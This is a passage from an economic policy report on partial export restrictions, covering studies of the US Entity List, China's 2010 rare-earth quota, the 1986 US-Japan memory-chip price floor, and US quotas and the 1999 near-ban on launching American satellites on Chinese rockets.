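Hayakawa and Yang also separated listed firms by how strictly BIS treated them, the closest existing test of a looser restriction against a tighter one. BIS reviewed licence applications case by case for some firms and presumed denial for most. Research spending didn't change significantly in either group. The firms under case-by-case review built up their inventories, probably because they feared a tighter rule, while the firms facing presumed denial received more government subsidies. The inventories and the subsidies could both have kept research going.

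The test is still weak. It covers few firms, and it would miss any slow response because it mostly covers the year of listing. BIS also chose which firms to treat more harshly, and the Chinese government may have supported those same firms because they mattered most. The results therefore don't show that a firm moved from one group to the other would have behaved like the firms in its new group.

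Suppliers seem to have done better than the listed firms. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), reports that shares in Chinese suppliers rose when one of their customers was added to the list. Those suppliers later earned higher profits and spent more on research. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in Chinese technology fields that feed into the fields of listed firms, but fell in fields that build on those fields.

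### Why the studies disagree

Findings of more patents under the 2007 rule and fewer under Entity List designations can both be right, largely because the restrictions took away different things. The 2007 rule covered certain products, so every Chinese company that could make them gained potential customers. A company placed on the Entity List can lose many different American inputs at once, along with its research partners.

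The results also depend on whose patents the researchers count. A firm that loses an input has to solve that problem with less money, while its potential supplier gains a new customer. Suppliers gained in both settings, which is the most consistent result in these studies.

The Entity List studies still reach different conclusions about the listed firms themselves, possibly because their samples differ. Cao and colleagues used firms listed between 2013 and 2019, while others included later years or firms listed long before. Comparison firms can also distort the estimates. If unlisted competitors increase their research because they fear being listed next, listed firms will look worse by comparison even if they haven't changed.

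Patents are a poor substitute for frontier capability. Han, Jiang and Mei found that Chinese firms in sectors whose technology had diverged further from America's produced more patents, but their productivity, profits and market values fell. China's earlier opening to trade had the opposite effect in the model of Ma and colleagues. Between 1996 and 2007, the sectors that faced more import competition increased their research more slowly but improved their technology faster. When foreign knowledge is easy to get, firms need to do less research themselves, so a surge in domestic research can be a sign that they have lost access to it.

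None of these studies measured how well the substitutes worked, so they cannot show that a country ends up with better technology than it would have had through trade.

### China's rare-earth quota of 2010

The best-measured partial restriction is China's own limit on exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use, mostly in small amounts, in magnets, batteries and catalysts. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. The cut for 2010 as a whole was 40%, according to Cao's *Making rare earths rarer*, because the year's first allocation had been larger. Shipments to Japan reportedly stopped that autumn during a dispute over a fishing boat, and in 2011 China added export taxes and further quotas.

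Prices outside China rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the metal. They peaked in 2011 and then declined gradually. China lifted the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to industries that use rare earths. They measured each industry's exposure by how much of each metal went into its products, directly and through its suppliers, and how easily other materials could replace the metal. They then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010, using patents and trade data from the 50 largest economies.

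Outside China, the exposed industries filed many more patents for ways to use less rare earth or none. Their exports also grew faster. Between 2010 and 2018, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation above average gained 0.35 percentage points of export growth a year, relative to earlier years and less exposed industries, or about 3% over eight years. Chinese industries, which still had plentiful rare earths, had no such gain, and the productivity of the exposed ones fell relative to others.

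The rare earth quota therefore failed to give Chinese manufacturers the expected advantage. Alfaro and colleagues explain this with a model in which rare earths are hard to replace with labour. If technology stays fixed, expensive rare earths hurt foreign manufacturers and help Chinese ones. But because rare earths are hard to replace, a higher price makes it much more profitable to invent ways of using less of them. When the model includes such inventions, they offset almost all of the foreign manufacturers' losses.

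The response came mainly from manufacturers that used the metals. New mines were slow to open, and the American mine at Mountain Pass closed in bankruptcy soon after it reopened, around the time China lifted its quota. It did not restart until 2018. Manufacturers that had learned to use less of the metals could keep that benefit after prices fell, but a mine needed prices to stay high.

Chinese AI developers may respond to scarce chips as the manufacturers did, by getting more from each one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution article suggesting that controls may speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently. The comparison is limited because compute is one of the main inputs of an AI model, whereas rare earths are a tiny part of most products. China's quota also raised costs for competing manufacturers in Japan, Europe and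 America, while US chip controls raise costs for Chinese developers and leave their American competitors free to buy chips. Those competitors can copy any efficiency method that becomes public.

### Costs to the restricting country's firms

Export controls also harm the seller's country. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied American companies whose Chinese customers appeared on the Entity List or one of two similar BIS lists. The suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks lent to them on tighter terms.

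US suppliers also ended relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared that the goods would reach listed firms. Over the next three years, these suppliers didn't find new customers at home or in friendly countries. The listed firms found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States sold more. Crosignani and colleagues suggest supporting domestic demand for the restricted products.

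The share-price figure measures the losses investors expected across a wide range of industries. A company with a waiting list, as Nvidia had in 2026, should find it much easier to replace lost customers.

There is less agreement about whether the losses reduce American innovation. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending among the suppliers they studied. CSIS looked at thirty firms in 2024 and found no harm to innovation, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. But Liu, Ruan and Zheng report that the patents of affected American suppliers became less valuable. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, Girishankar and Borman accept that controls reduce American companies' sales, but argue that the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On that view, the sales that went to foreign suppliers are a bigger concern than the $130 billion, because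 American firms lost the business and China still got the goods.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

No published study compares a fee, a quota and a ban on the same product for similar buyers. Most studies compare restricted firms or products with unrestricted ones, which shows whether restrictions matter but not whether a milder one would have led to less substitution. Hayakawa and Yang come closest by comparing two degrees of strictness under the same licensing system. The US fee on AI chips is too new for researchers to have years of data on Chinese research or output.

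Nobody has measured how the response changes as a restriction tightens. Liu and colleagues classed firms only as affected or unaffected. Alfaro and colleagues measured how much each industry depended on rare earths, but every industry outside China faced much the same restrictions, and the quota, the export taxes and the halt in shipments to Japan overlapped. Their results therefore cannot show what a quota half as tight would have done.

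The effect of loosening a restriction is also unknown. Advocates of selling chips to China often assume that renewed imports would discourage investment in domestic chips. But companies that have built factories and trained engineers may not give them up when imports return, particularly if they expect another restriction. China's removal of its rare-earth quota in 2015 could have tested this, but the export estimates combine 2010 to 2018 into a single period.

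## A price floor on the rival's exports: Japanese memory chips, 1986–1996

Most of the studies in the last section could not show who ends up making the better product. The memory-chip dispute between the United States and Japan is only one case, but we now know which companies survived it. It mainly concerned dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. DRAMs from different makers are almost interchangeable, and every few years a new generation stores four times as much as the last.

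### The dumping cases

Japanese companies raised their share of the world DRAM market from under 30% in 1978 to 75% in 1986, while the American share fell from 70% to 20%, according to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). From 1978 to 1985, Japanese companies put about 28% of their sales into new plant and equipment, compared with 16% for American ones. Many of the Japanese companies had close ties to a large bank, so they could keep building factories during slumps, when American companies cut back.

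In 1985 a slowdown in computer sales shrank the DRAM market by about 60%. The price of a 256K chip fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by the middle of 1985. Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor left the DRAM business, and Mostek went bankrupt. Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho, were the only American firms still selling DRAMs to other companies. American memory producers lost $2 billion in 1985–86 and their Japanese competitors reportedly lost $4 billion, according to a Tech Monitor article that defends the later agreement.

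Micron filed a dumping complaint in June 1985. In US trade law, a foreign company dumps when it sells in America for less than "fair value". Officials normally use the company's home-market price as fair value, but if that price is below cost, they use their own estimate of production cost plus a profit. Three other American companies complained about EPROMs, a type of memory chip that stores programs, and the Commerce Department opened its own case on DRAMs of 256K and above. The department's preliminary findings would have led to duties of 20% to 109% on those DRAMs and up to 188% on EPROMs, to offset the gap between Japanese prices and fair value.

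These figures don't show that Japanese companies were trying to drive out American ones. A company might spend $10 to make a new chip in the first year and $4 in the second, because it learns from the first year's production. If it sells the same number each year at $8, it loses $2 a chip at first and then earns $4. This is a sensible plan when costs fall this quickly, but American officials would treat the first year's sales as dumping. According to *Flawed Policy*, Jeffrey Hart's 1997 review of *Mismanaged Trade* (1996), the book's author, the economist Kenneth Flamm, argued that the officials had confused such "forward pricing" with an attempt to destroy competitors.

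### How the floor worked

The two governments settled the cases with an agreement signed in September 1986. Each quarter, the Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company from that company's reported costs. Companies with low costs had low minimums, so they could still undercut the others. The Japanese companies kept the price increase, which would have gone to the US Treasury under duties.

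If a price floor applies only in the United States, American buyers want fewer chips, and Japanese companies sell the surplus elsewhere for less. American computer makers then pay more than their foreign competitors, and American chipmakers still face cheap Japanese chips in Europe and Asia. In early 1986 Japan offered a floor for the US market alone, and the American side refused it for this reason. But on sales to third countries, the *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986) commits Japan only to "monitor, as appropriate" costs and export prices. The US government read this as a promise to stop dumping worldwide, which Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) later denied having made.

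A secret side letter dealt with American access to Japan's chip market, where foreign companies held an 8.5% share. In the letter, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that this share would grow to slightly above 20% within five years, and said this could be achieved. The United States treated the letter as a commitment, while Japan denied having guaranteed anything.

MITI had no legal power to set prices, so it tried to raise them by reducing quantities, which in practice turned the price floor into a quota run by the exporting country. It published quarterly forecasts of supply and demand and pressed companies to keep their production close to them. In February 1987 it recommended a 10% cut in output. It had also just lowered the value above which a shipment needed an export licence, from 1 million yen to 50,000. This almost doubled the number of applications, and some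 took months to process, according to *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a panel report under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

At first some chips got around the quota. Prices stayed lower in Asia than in America, and Irwin repeats stories of traders who flew chips to Canada or Mexico and drove them across the border. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 was worth around $50,000 a trip. In March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki into selling DRAMs below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and US officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators.

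In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Officials attributed $135 million of this to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market access. They chose products made by the large electronics companies that also made the chips. Irwin reports that these companies then followed MITI's guidance more closely, and that some MITI officials were said to be secretly pleased. The United States lifted the dumping part of the sanctions by November but kept the rest until 1991.

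The European Community complained that Washington and Tokyo were raising prices for European buyers, and in 1988 the GATT panel ruled against Japan's controls on sales to third countries. The following year, Japan said it would check export prices only after shipment and abolish the committee responsible for the forecasts, according to the trade news service SUNS (1989).

When the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991 for another five years, they dropped the price floors, which had lasted five years and which American computer makers had organised against. They also moved the 20% target from the side letter into the main text, stating that it was not a guarantee. The foreign share reached 20.2% at the end of 1992.

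### Where the money went

The Commerce Department based its first minimum prices on old cost data, and the US price of a 256K DRAM almost doubled within weeks. The price fell back when the department issued lower minimums the next quarter, then rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although memory chips of that age normally get cheaper. Prices under long-term contracts in Japan hardly changed.

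Market analysts estimated that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit (1M) DRAMs, the next generation, in 1988. Only part of this was scarcity rent, because computer sales were growing quickly again and profits would have recovered somewhat without any agreement. Irwin thinks the price rise came mainly from demand, together with MITI's production cuts, which had by then held back investment in capacity.

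In a rough attempt to isolate the agreement's effect, the economists Hufbauer and Elliott, cited by Irwin, estimated that American buyers lost $1.2 billion, while foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and American chipmakers gained $260 million. Foreign companies thus received about 70% of what buyers lost, and American companies about 22%. Most of the foreign gain probably went to Japan, since Japanese firms accounted for about 90% of memory producers, according to *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin 1994).

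The price floors were most profitable for Japanese producers in markets they already dominated. EPROMs had price floors too, but their prices did not surge in 1988. American companies had never left that market and Japan's share of it was much smaller, so Japanese producers could not raise the price much by holding back supply.

Japanese DRAM makers also seem to have learned to restrain competition on their own. From 1989 MITI intervened less, yet American prices stayed well above the estimated minimums, so the floor was no longer keeping them up. Flamm concluded that the agreement had created a cartel, first under MITI's guidance and then as a private arrangement. Krishna's model of trade restrictions predicts a similar outcome, although high prices in a growing market do not prove collusion.

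American computer makers bore much of the cost. Flamm estimated that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. That seems high for computers in general, because chips of all kinds made up about 15% of the value of American computer output in 1986, or $90 of a $600 machine, and the price floors covered only some of them. Another calculation that Irwin cites suggests that the agreement eliminated one American job in computer manufacturing for each one it saved in DRAMs.

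The floor didn't apply to sales inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers gained an advantage over foreign ones that had to pay more for memory. Baldwin argues that the floor did more harm to American industry than to Japanese industry, both for this reason and because it didn't account for the learning curve.

### Did the floor pay for Japan's next generation of chips?

The profits were large enough to matter. Japanese companies earned $1.2 billion on 1M chips in 1988, more than the combined $755 million that NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu planned to invest in the year to March 1988. The investment figure comes from *Japanese rein in chip output*, a December 1987 news report.

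But the dates don't fit the claim that this money made the next generation possible. According to the same report, the companies were already preparing to mass-produce four-megabit (4M) chips, which reached the market in 1989, so they had started spending on them before the most profitable year. They had also kept investing through the losses of 1985, which suggests that a lack of cash didn't limit them.

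Japanese chipmakers did not rush to build new factories after the agreement. Toshiba planned to cut its investment from 53 billion yen to 30 billion, and NEC planned no increase, though Fujitsu raised its budget. Companies that profit from scarce supply have good reason to build slowly. *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, an early analysis of the price floor, argues that the floor forced a cut in capacity. If so, it left Japanese companies with more money for research but less manufacturing experience.

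The windfall probably made it easier to pay for the 4M chip and the generation after it, but there is no good evidence that Japan would have reached either one later without the windfall.

### The companies outside the agreement

High world prices also benefited producers not bound by a minimum price, above all in South Korea. Irwin says these prices sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Samsung had begun developing DRAMs only in 1983 and had licensed technology from Micron in 1984. In 1987–88, Toshiba and other leading companies moved on to newer chips, and 256K DRAMs became scarce. Samsung concentrated on the 256K chip and made a net profit of 320 billion won in a single year, about $400 million at the time, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

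The museum attributes the shortage to the change of chip generations, and Irwin attributes the high prices to demand and the production cuts. These explanations are compatible. A newcomer with an older product did well because the established companies were not making enough of it, and MITI had encouraged them to make less.

The American companies that had stayed in DRAMs also did well. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAMs provided as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. But none of the companies that had left came back. Seven large American companies, including IBM, backed a joint venture called U.S. Memories to make DRAMs, but it collapsed in January 1990 because other big buyers would not commit to its chips. The policy was meant partly to revive American memory production, but it also gave American companies a reason to work with a new foreign producer.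 Intel resold DRAMs made by Samsung and other contractors, and by 1989 its sales from this business were about $100 million.

In 1992 Micron filed a dumping complaint against the Korean companies. Korea offered the United States an agreement modelled on the Japanese one, including price monitoring and measurable growth in American sales. Micron opposed it because it expected high duties. The Commerce Department's preliminary figures had been as high as 87%, but the final duties ranged from 0.74% to 7.19%.

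### Why Japan later lost the market

By about 1994 Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the largest DRAM maker. In the early 2000s the four largest were Samsung and Hynix of Korea, Micron, and Infineon of Germany, according to The Globalist's *Memory Loss*. The price floor had raised Japanese profits while it lasted, so the agreement can have caused Japan's decline only indirectly, by helping the Koreans.

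Korean companies might have entered anyway. They had already chosen before 1986 to make DRAMs, and the chips were a standard product that a newcomer could sell to anyone. The windfall of 1987–88 gave them money to survive the next slump and build the next factory, so it probably brought their challenge forward by some years, though nobody has measured how many.

The exchange rate hurt Japanese exporters more directly. The yen averaged 245 to the dollar in 1975–85 and 119 in 1990–95, according to VLSI Research (2012), a market research firm. A chip that cost 1,000 yen to make therefore went from about $4.10 to $8.40, before any savings from better production. Japanese banks also became less willing to lend after property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, so chipmakers lost the steady finance that had let them invest through slumps. They needed it because each generation of chips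 required expensive new factories. VLSI Research adds that American companies deliberately gave Korean ones technology and support to weaken Japan, but this is harder to verify than the exchange rate.

The growth of the personal computer helps to explain why America recovered its position in chips as a whole. The memory market grew by almost 15% a year in 1984–88 but only about 7% a year in 1988–92, while sales of microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20% a year. Intel and other American companies had moved into those products, partly because Japanese competition had pushed them out of memory. The growth of the personal computer doesn't explain why Japan lost DRAMs to Korea, since both countries' companies were selling memory to the same computer makers.

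Defenders of the agreement have two good arguments. The first is that Micron, now the only large American DRAM maker, was then small and made only memory chips, so it might not have survived the slump without higher prices. The second is that American sales in Japan rose. Flamm's data show increases across all types of chip, so the gain did not come only from growing Japanese demand for microprocessors. Hart accepts that this part of the agreement succeeded, but notes that Sematech, a research consortium that the US government helped to fund from 1988, may also have contributed. Neither argument contradicts the criticism of the price floor, because the market-access target could have existed without it, as it did after 1991, and a subsidy could have kept Micron alive without enriching its Japanese competitors.

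*How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War with China* (2020) observes that American chipmakers wanted intervention against Japan in the 1980s but opposed the recent export controls aimed at China. Their position changed because limits on Japanese sales raised the price of what American companies sold, while limits on Chinese purchases lost them customers.

The price floor raised Japanese chipmakers' income for several years, and they did not visibly fall behind in technology. They lost their lead when companies outside the agreement could make the same chips for less. The floor had helped to finance those companies, though its American negotiators had not planned this. Korea, not the United States, became the new leader in memory chips.

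## A quota on the rival's sales, then a near-ban: rockets and satellites

In 1989, three years after the memory-chip agreement, the United States began to limit China's sales of rocket launches, this time with an explicit quota. China agreed to launch no more than nine satellites for foreign customers in six years, and Russia and Ukraine later accepted similar limits. In 1999 the United States barred almost all American satellites from launching on Chinese rockets.

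### How an export licence could limit a foreign rocket

The owner of a communications satellite usually buys the satellite from one company and the launch from another. The US government had no authority over Chinese rockets, but it could stop most satellites from being launched on them, because any satellite that was made in America or contained American parts needed a US export licence to go to a Chinese launch site. Nearly all commercial communications satellites fit that description, as Smith explains in *China's Space Program* (1998), a report for Congress.

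The question first came up in 1988, when AsiaSat of Hong Kong and Aussat of Australia wanted to launch three satellites, all built by the American company Hughes, on China's Long March rockets. The Chinese offer would have saved Aussat about $80 million, or 20% of the cost of its system, according to *The international trade in launch services* (van Fenema, 1999). American rocket makers objected that they could not compete with a state-owned company that didn't have to cover its costs. Hughes and other satellite makers wanted cheap launches because, by Hughes's account, a launch made up more than half the cost of a satellite in orbit.

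President Reagan approved the licences on several conditions, including a trade agreement on launches. A State Department official told Congress that if the satellites had been British, the United States might have vetoed their export on security grounds, but it couldn't have demanded a trade agreement. Because the satellites were American, the United States could set terms for all of China's launches for foreign customers.

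US officials also wanted to discourage missile sales. A rocket that launches satellites is much like a ballistic missile. Zaborsky (2000), in *Economics vs. Nonproliferation*, describes how officials hoped that legal launch business would give the three countries something to lose if they sold missiles. Russia, for example, received its first quota in return for cancelling a sale of rocket-engine technology to India. The quotas were therefore partly a reward, unlike most of the restrictions in this report.

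### The agreements

All the quotas covered launches to geostationary orbit, about 35,900 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same spot on the ground. Most large communications satellites went there.

| Agreement | Basic quota | Maximum if the market grew | Price gap that could lead to a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1989–1994 | 9 | – | Not defined |
| China, 1995–2001 | 11, plus 4 from the earlier agreement | 16, plus the same 4 | 15% |
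| Russia, 1993–2000 | 8, plus 1 already agreed | Open to negotiation | 7.5% |
| Russia, as amended in 1996 | 15, plus the same 1 | 19, plus the same 1 | 15% |
| Ukraine, 1996–2001 | 5, plus 11 for American-led ventures | 6, plus 14 | 15% |

The 1995 agreement allowed China to launch 11 satellites for international customers, not counting four named satellites that came under the 1989 agreement, according to the text reproduced by Japan's space agency in JAXA's *Trade issues and Market Participation*. Some accounts give the quota as 15 because they include those four. A later article of the agreement, in JAXA's *Consultations*, raised the 11 to 13 if the world market averaged at least 20 launches a year for three years, and to 16 if it did so for four.

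The negotiators expected only 12 to 15 launches a year. By 1999–2000 the average was about 30, according to Zaborsky. That was at least twice the number expected, while China's allowance could rise by less than half. A fixed quota tightens as demand grows, and the clauses for raising the quota only partly solved this problem.

The price rules were looser than the floors on Japanese memory chips. If a Chinese bid was more than 15% below a Western one, the United States could ask for talks, where China could point to the extra costs of using its rockets. For instance, insurance might cost 1–4% more, and transport, security and other support might add $4–6 million. The earlier 1989 agreement had required only prices "on a par" with those of other launch companies, so when China offered to launch a satellite for the Arabsat consortium for $25 million in 1990, the two governments had no agreed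 way to decide whether that was too low.

Russia's terms were at first stricter than China's. The 1993 *Agreement Regarding International Trade in Commercial Space Launch Services* between the United States and Russia also limited Russia to two of these launches in any twelve months. Russia complained after China and Ukraine got better terms, and the 1996 amendment gave it roughly the same terms.

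The quota on Ukrainian launches favoured an American company. Burnett and Lihani (1996), in *U.S. National Space Policy and Bilateral Launch Service Agreements*, explain that 11 of the 16 basic launches were reserved for joint ventures under American control. The two governments agreed that this included Sea Launch, a Boeing-led venture that planned to launch Ukrainian rockets from a floating platform in the Pacific.

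### Did the quotas slow these industries or keep them in business?

Russia came close to its ceiling, but China and Ukraine did not, according to Zaborsky. That was true of China's second agreement, under which it had used only about three of its 11 new launches by September 1998. But China appears to have used up its first quota. By Smith's list, it launched five satellites to geostationary orbit for foreign or Hong Kong customers by the end of 1994, and the four carried over would bring the total to nine. One of the five replaced a satellite lost in an earlier launch, so officials may have counted it differently.

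Accidents were one reason. In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded and its debris killed six people. In February 1996 another, carrying a satellite that belonged to the international satellite organisation Intelsat, crashed into a village. China reported six deaths, but Western witnesses believed there were many more. Intelsat then cancelled two further launches.

China also could not count on getting licences for launches within the quota. Under the 1995 agreement, reproduced by JAXA, each export was decided case by case. Van Fenema recounts that President Bush suspended new licences for Chinese launches in 1991 because of missile sales, and that the Clinton administration imposed similar sanctions in 1993. Customers planning a launch several years ahead had to allow for the possibility of another suspension.

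The quota clearly limited Russia's sales. Lockheed, an American aerospace company, had formed a venture with the Russian companies Khrunichev and Energia in 1993 to sell launches on Russia's Proton rocket. As of July 1999, the venture had not won a competitive Proton contract since October 1997. Wilbor Trafton, who ran Lockheed's launch sales, told the Senate that customers were asking for the right to cancel without penalty if the quota blocked their launch.

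Trafton testified that Lockheed had transferred about $1.5 billion to Russia since the partnership began, and that joint projects gave about 100,000 skilled Russian workers regular pay. He had reason to stress these benefits because he was asking the Senate to end the quota, but his figures suggest that the business was important to an industry whose state orders had collapsed.

The price band may also have raised what Russia earned on each launch. Inmarsat, a satellite organisation for shipping, bought launches for four satellites of the same series in the early 1990s. It paid about $62 million each for two American launches, $61.6 million for a European one and $36 million for a Proton, according to testimony quoted by van Fenema. Adapting the satellite for the Proton and insuring it were expected to add $10 million. The Proton launch was exempt from the band, but if the 7.5% limit had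 applied and officials had allowed for the extra $10 million, Russia would have had to charge about $47 million to avoid a review. It would have earned about $11 million more if Inmarsat had still chosen the Proton.

Hughes complained in 1994 that the agreements set minimum Chinese and Russian prices at the expense of satellite makers and gave American rocket companies less reason to invest. Europe's Arianespace, which had about 60% of the commercial market in 1995, benefited from the limits on its competitors but faced none itself.

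The quota probably did more to keep Russia's rocket industry in business than to slow it. Russia would probably have sold more launches in the late 1990s with free access to American satellites, but the United States had previously refused to license any satellites for launch by Russia, so the quota gave Russia access it had not had before. US officials wanted to keep the industry in business because they feared that unpaid rocket engineers would find work in countries such as Iran.

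The money did not quickly give Russia better rockets. The Proton was a Soviet design from the 1960s, and its intended successor, the Angara, first flew only in 2014. The United States made the clearest technical gain. Lockheed bought the RD-180 engine for its Atlas 3 and Atlas 5 rockets, and Trafton described it as far ahead of American engines. The Atlas 5 later launched American military satellites, so the United States came to depend on a Russian engine. Congress moved to end that dependence after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

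The quotas had mixed results as political leverage. Ukraine built a good record on missile exports, and President Clinton lifted its quota in June 2000. In 1999 Clinton raised Russia's quota from 16 to 20 after its parliament passed a law against transfers of missile technology, but some Russian organisations continued to work with Iran. China promised restraint several times, yet American intelligence agencies continued to report that it was helping Pakistan's missile programme.

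Lockheed and Boeing both made rockets, but they lobbied against the quotas once they were also selling Russian and Ukrainian launches. The quota agreement with Russia lapsed at the end of 2000, and the one with China lapsed a year later.

### The near-ban of 1999

The 1996 crash led to the near-ban. Insurers refused to cover more Chinese launches until outside experts had reviewed China's explanation of the failure. The American company Loral, which had built the lost satellite, led a review team that included people from Hughes. Loral sent the team's report to China before telling the State Department. A classified Pentagon study reportedly concluded that the exchange had helped China make its nuclear missiles more reliable, but Loral insisted it had transferred no technology.

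Congress responded in October 1998 by returning commercial satellites to the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods, effective March 1999. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern exports of everything on that list. The Clinton administration had moved commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list, which had looser controls, in 1996.

China launched several American satellites before 1996, when many of them were still on the stricter Munitions List, so the list alone did not prevent such launches. A law passed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 banned exporting satellites to China for launch, but the president could waive the ban in the national interest. Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects, according to van Fenema. Approvals stopped after the Loral affair, and no American-built commercial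 satellite has flown on a Chinese rocket since 1999.

The rules also applied to American parts in foreign satellites, so a European manufacturer that used even one controlled American component needed US permission to launch from China. Under the quota, a customer could still choose a Chinese rocket if a slot was free and the US granted a licence, but under the near-ban it could do so only if its satellite had no controlled American parts.

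### China's launch industry before and after

According to Smith's list, 19 of China's 33 launches between April 1990 and September 1998 carried American-built satellites. Some of these satellites belonged to Chinese companies. Several launches were for Iridium, an American satellite-phone company, and the quota didn't cover them because they went to low orbits. Launches of American-built satellites stopped after 1999. China resumed launching foreign-built satellites on 12 April 2005, with one from the French company Alcatel that was designed to avoid American controls.

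The lost business did not visibly harm China's rockets. By about 2002 China had reported 28 successful launches in a row, according to *China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers*, from the Congressional Research Service. Twelve of these were before September 1998, so most of the recovery from the earlier failures came before the near-ban. Eight of the twelve carried American-built satellites, which gave Chinese engineers practice and income. The foreign experts' advice may also have helped, but the launch record alone cannot show how much.

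China put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003 and has since built a space station. In 2024 it attempted 68 orbital launches, more than any country except the United States and roughly seventeen times its annual average in 1990–98. Most of the recent launches carried satellites for China itself. This growth does not show that the near-ban helped China's space industry, because China had already announced plans for crewed flight and a space station in 1992, and the United States withheld satellites and customers, not engines or other rocket parts that China would have had to replace.

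The near-ban affected satellite buying more directly, because Chinese operators stopped ordering satellites subject to US export rules. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, published in 2006, counted more than six orders that went to European and Israeli companies instead, and put the loss to the US economy at $1.5–3 billion. So in the early years, much of the money went to other foreign suppliers rather than Chinese manufacturers.

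China was also developing a large communications satellite, the DFH-4, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. These sales gave its rockets foreign customers that did not need American permission. The Nigerian satellite failed in 2008, about eighteen months after launch, and China later replaced it. The near-ban probably gave China more reason to build such satellites. But China had launched an earlier model in 1994, when it could still buy American ones, so it would probably have developed the DFH-4 anyway.

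China's commercial launch business has never reached the position it might have had with open access to Western satellites. Since 1999, its foreign customers have mostly been governments that bought a satellite and its launch together, often with Chinese loans. The restriction cost China foreign income but did not stop its government from paying for better rockets.

### Satellites without American parts

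Alcatel began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, which had no parts controlled by the American rules, in 2002. Its share of the world market rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004, according to the Space Review.

American manufacturers lost market share over the same years. A 2007 study led by the US Air Force's research laboratory put their share of world satellite manufacturing at 63% in 1996–1998 and 41% in 2002–2005. The Space Review reports a count of commercial communications satellites in which the American share fell from an average of 83% before 1999 to 50% afterwards. The two sources give different levels, but in both the share fell by between a third and two-fifths.

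Some customers left because of the rules. Arabsat had traditionally bought from Lockheed Martin, but in 2003 it ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium, mainly because it feared that export controls would delay delivery. Telesat of Canada also turned to Astrium after tiring of the paperwork. In the Air Force study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of ITAR licensing. The losses equalled only about 1% of American space revenue but 17% of foreign sales.

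In *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020), Hoffner argues that the rules explain much less of the decline than their critics claimed. The telecom industry collapsed in 2000–2001, and the American satellite-phone companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. European governments were also developing their own space industry, including the Galileo navigation system, for reasons unrelated to American controls, such as military security and jobs.

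The telecom collapse could have reduced American manufacturers' share only if it hurt them more than their rivals, and it probably did. Iridium alone launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999, which would have raised the American share in the years that critics used as their starting point. Part of the later fall would then have been a return to normal after an unusual boom.

The timing also weakens the case against the rules. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Most satellites launched in 1996–1998 were therefore ordered while the Munitions List still covered many commercial satellites, so those years are a poor measure of how the industry performed under looser controls. The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the list. It might have been higher without the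 controls, but they had not caused a permanent decline.

Building a satellite without controlled American parts was difficult. By 2013 Thales, which took over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped the line marketed as free of them. A State Department investigation found that the most profitable model had contained such parts all along, because suppliers such as Aeroflex of New York had not obtained the required licences. Chinese rockets had thus carried satellites that the near-ban should have stopped, and fewer American parts had been replaced than it had seemed.

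The rules probably led American companies to lose some contracts, particularly from Chinese operators, and helped Alcatel for about a decade. They explain only part of the fall in market share.

In November 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites and their parts back to the Commerce Department's export control list, which made it easier to sell them to allies and share technical information. Congress agreed on the condition that the embargo on China stay in place. The embargo applies to any American content in a satellite, however minor, so the reform did not help European manufacturers that wanted to launch satellites with American parts from China.

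In October 2024 the Commerce Department removed licence requirements for exporting some spacecraft, including certain remote-sensing satellites, to Australia, Canada and Britain. It also eased the rules on less sensitive parts for more than 40 countries. Satellites with American parts still could not be launched on Chinese rockets.

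## Selling engines but withholding the know-how: India and China

Russia cancelled only part of its deal with India in exchange for its first launch quota. It withheld the technology for making a rocket engine but kept selling India the engines. Under this kind of partial restriction, a rival can buy the finished product but not the designs, production methods and training it needs to make its own. The rival has the capability for as long as the seller keeps delivering. The seller keeps the income from sales and can threaten to stop deliveries.

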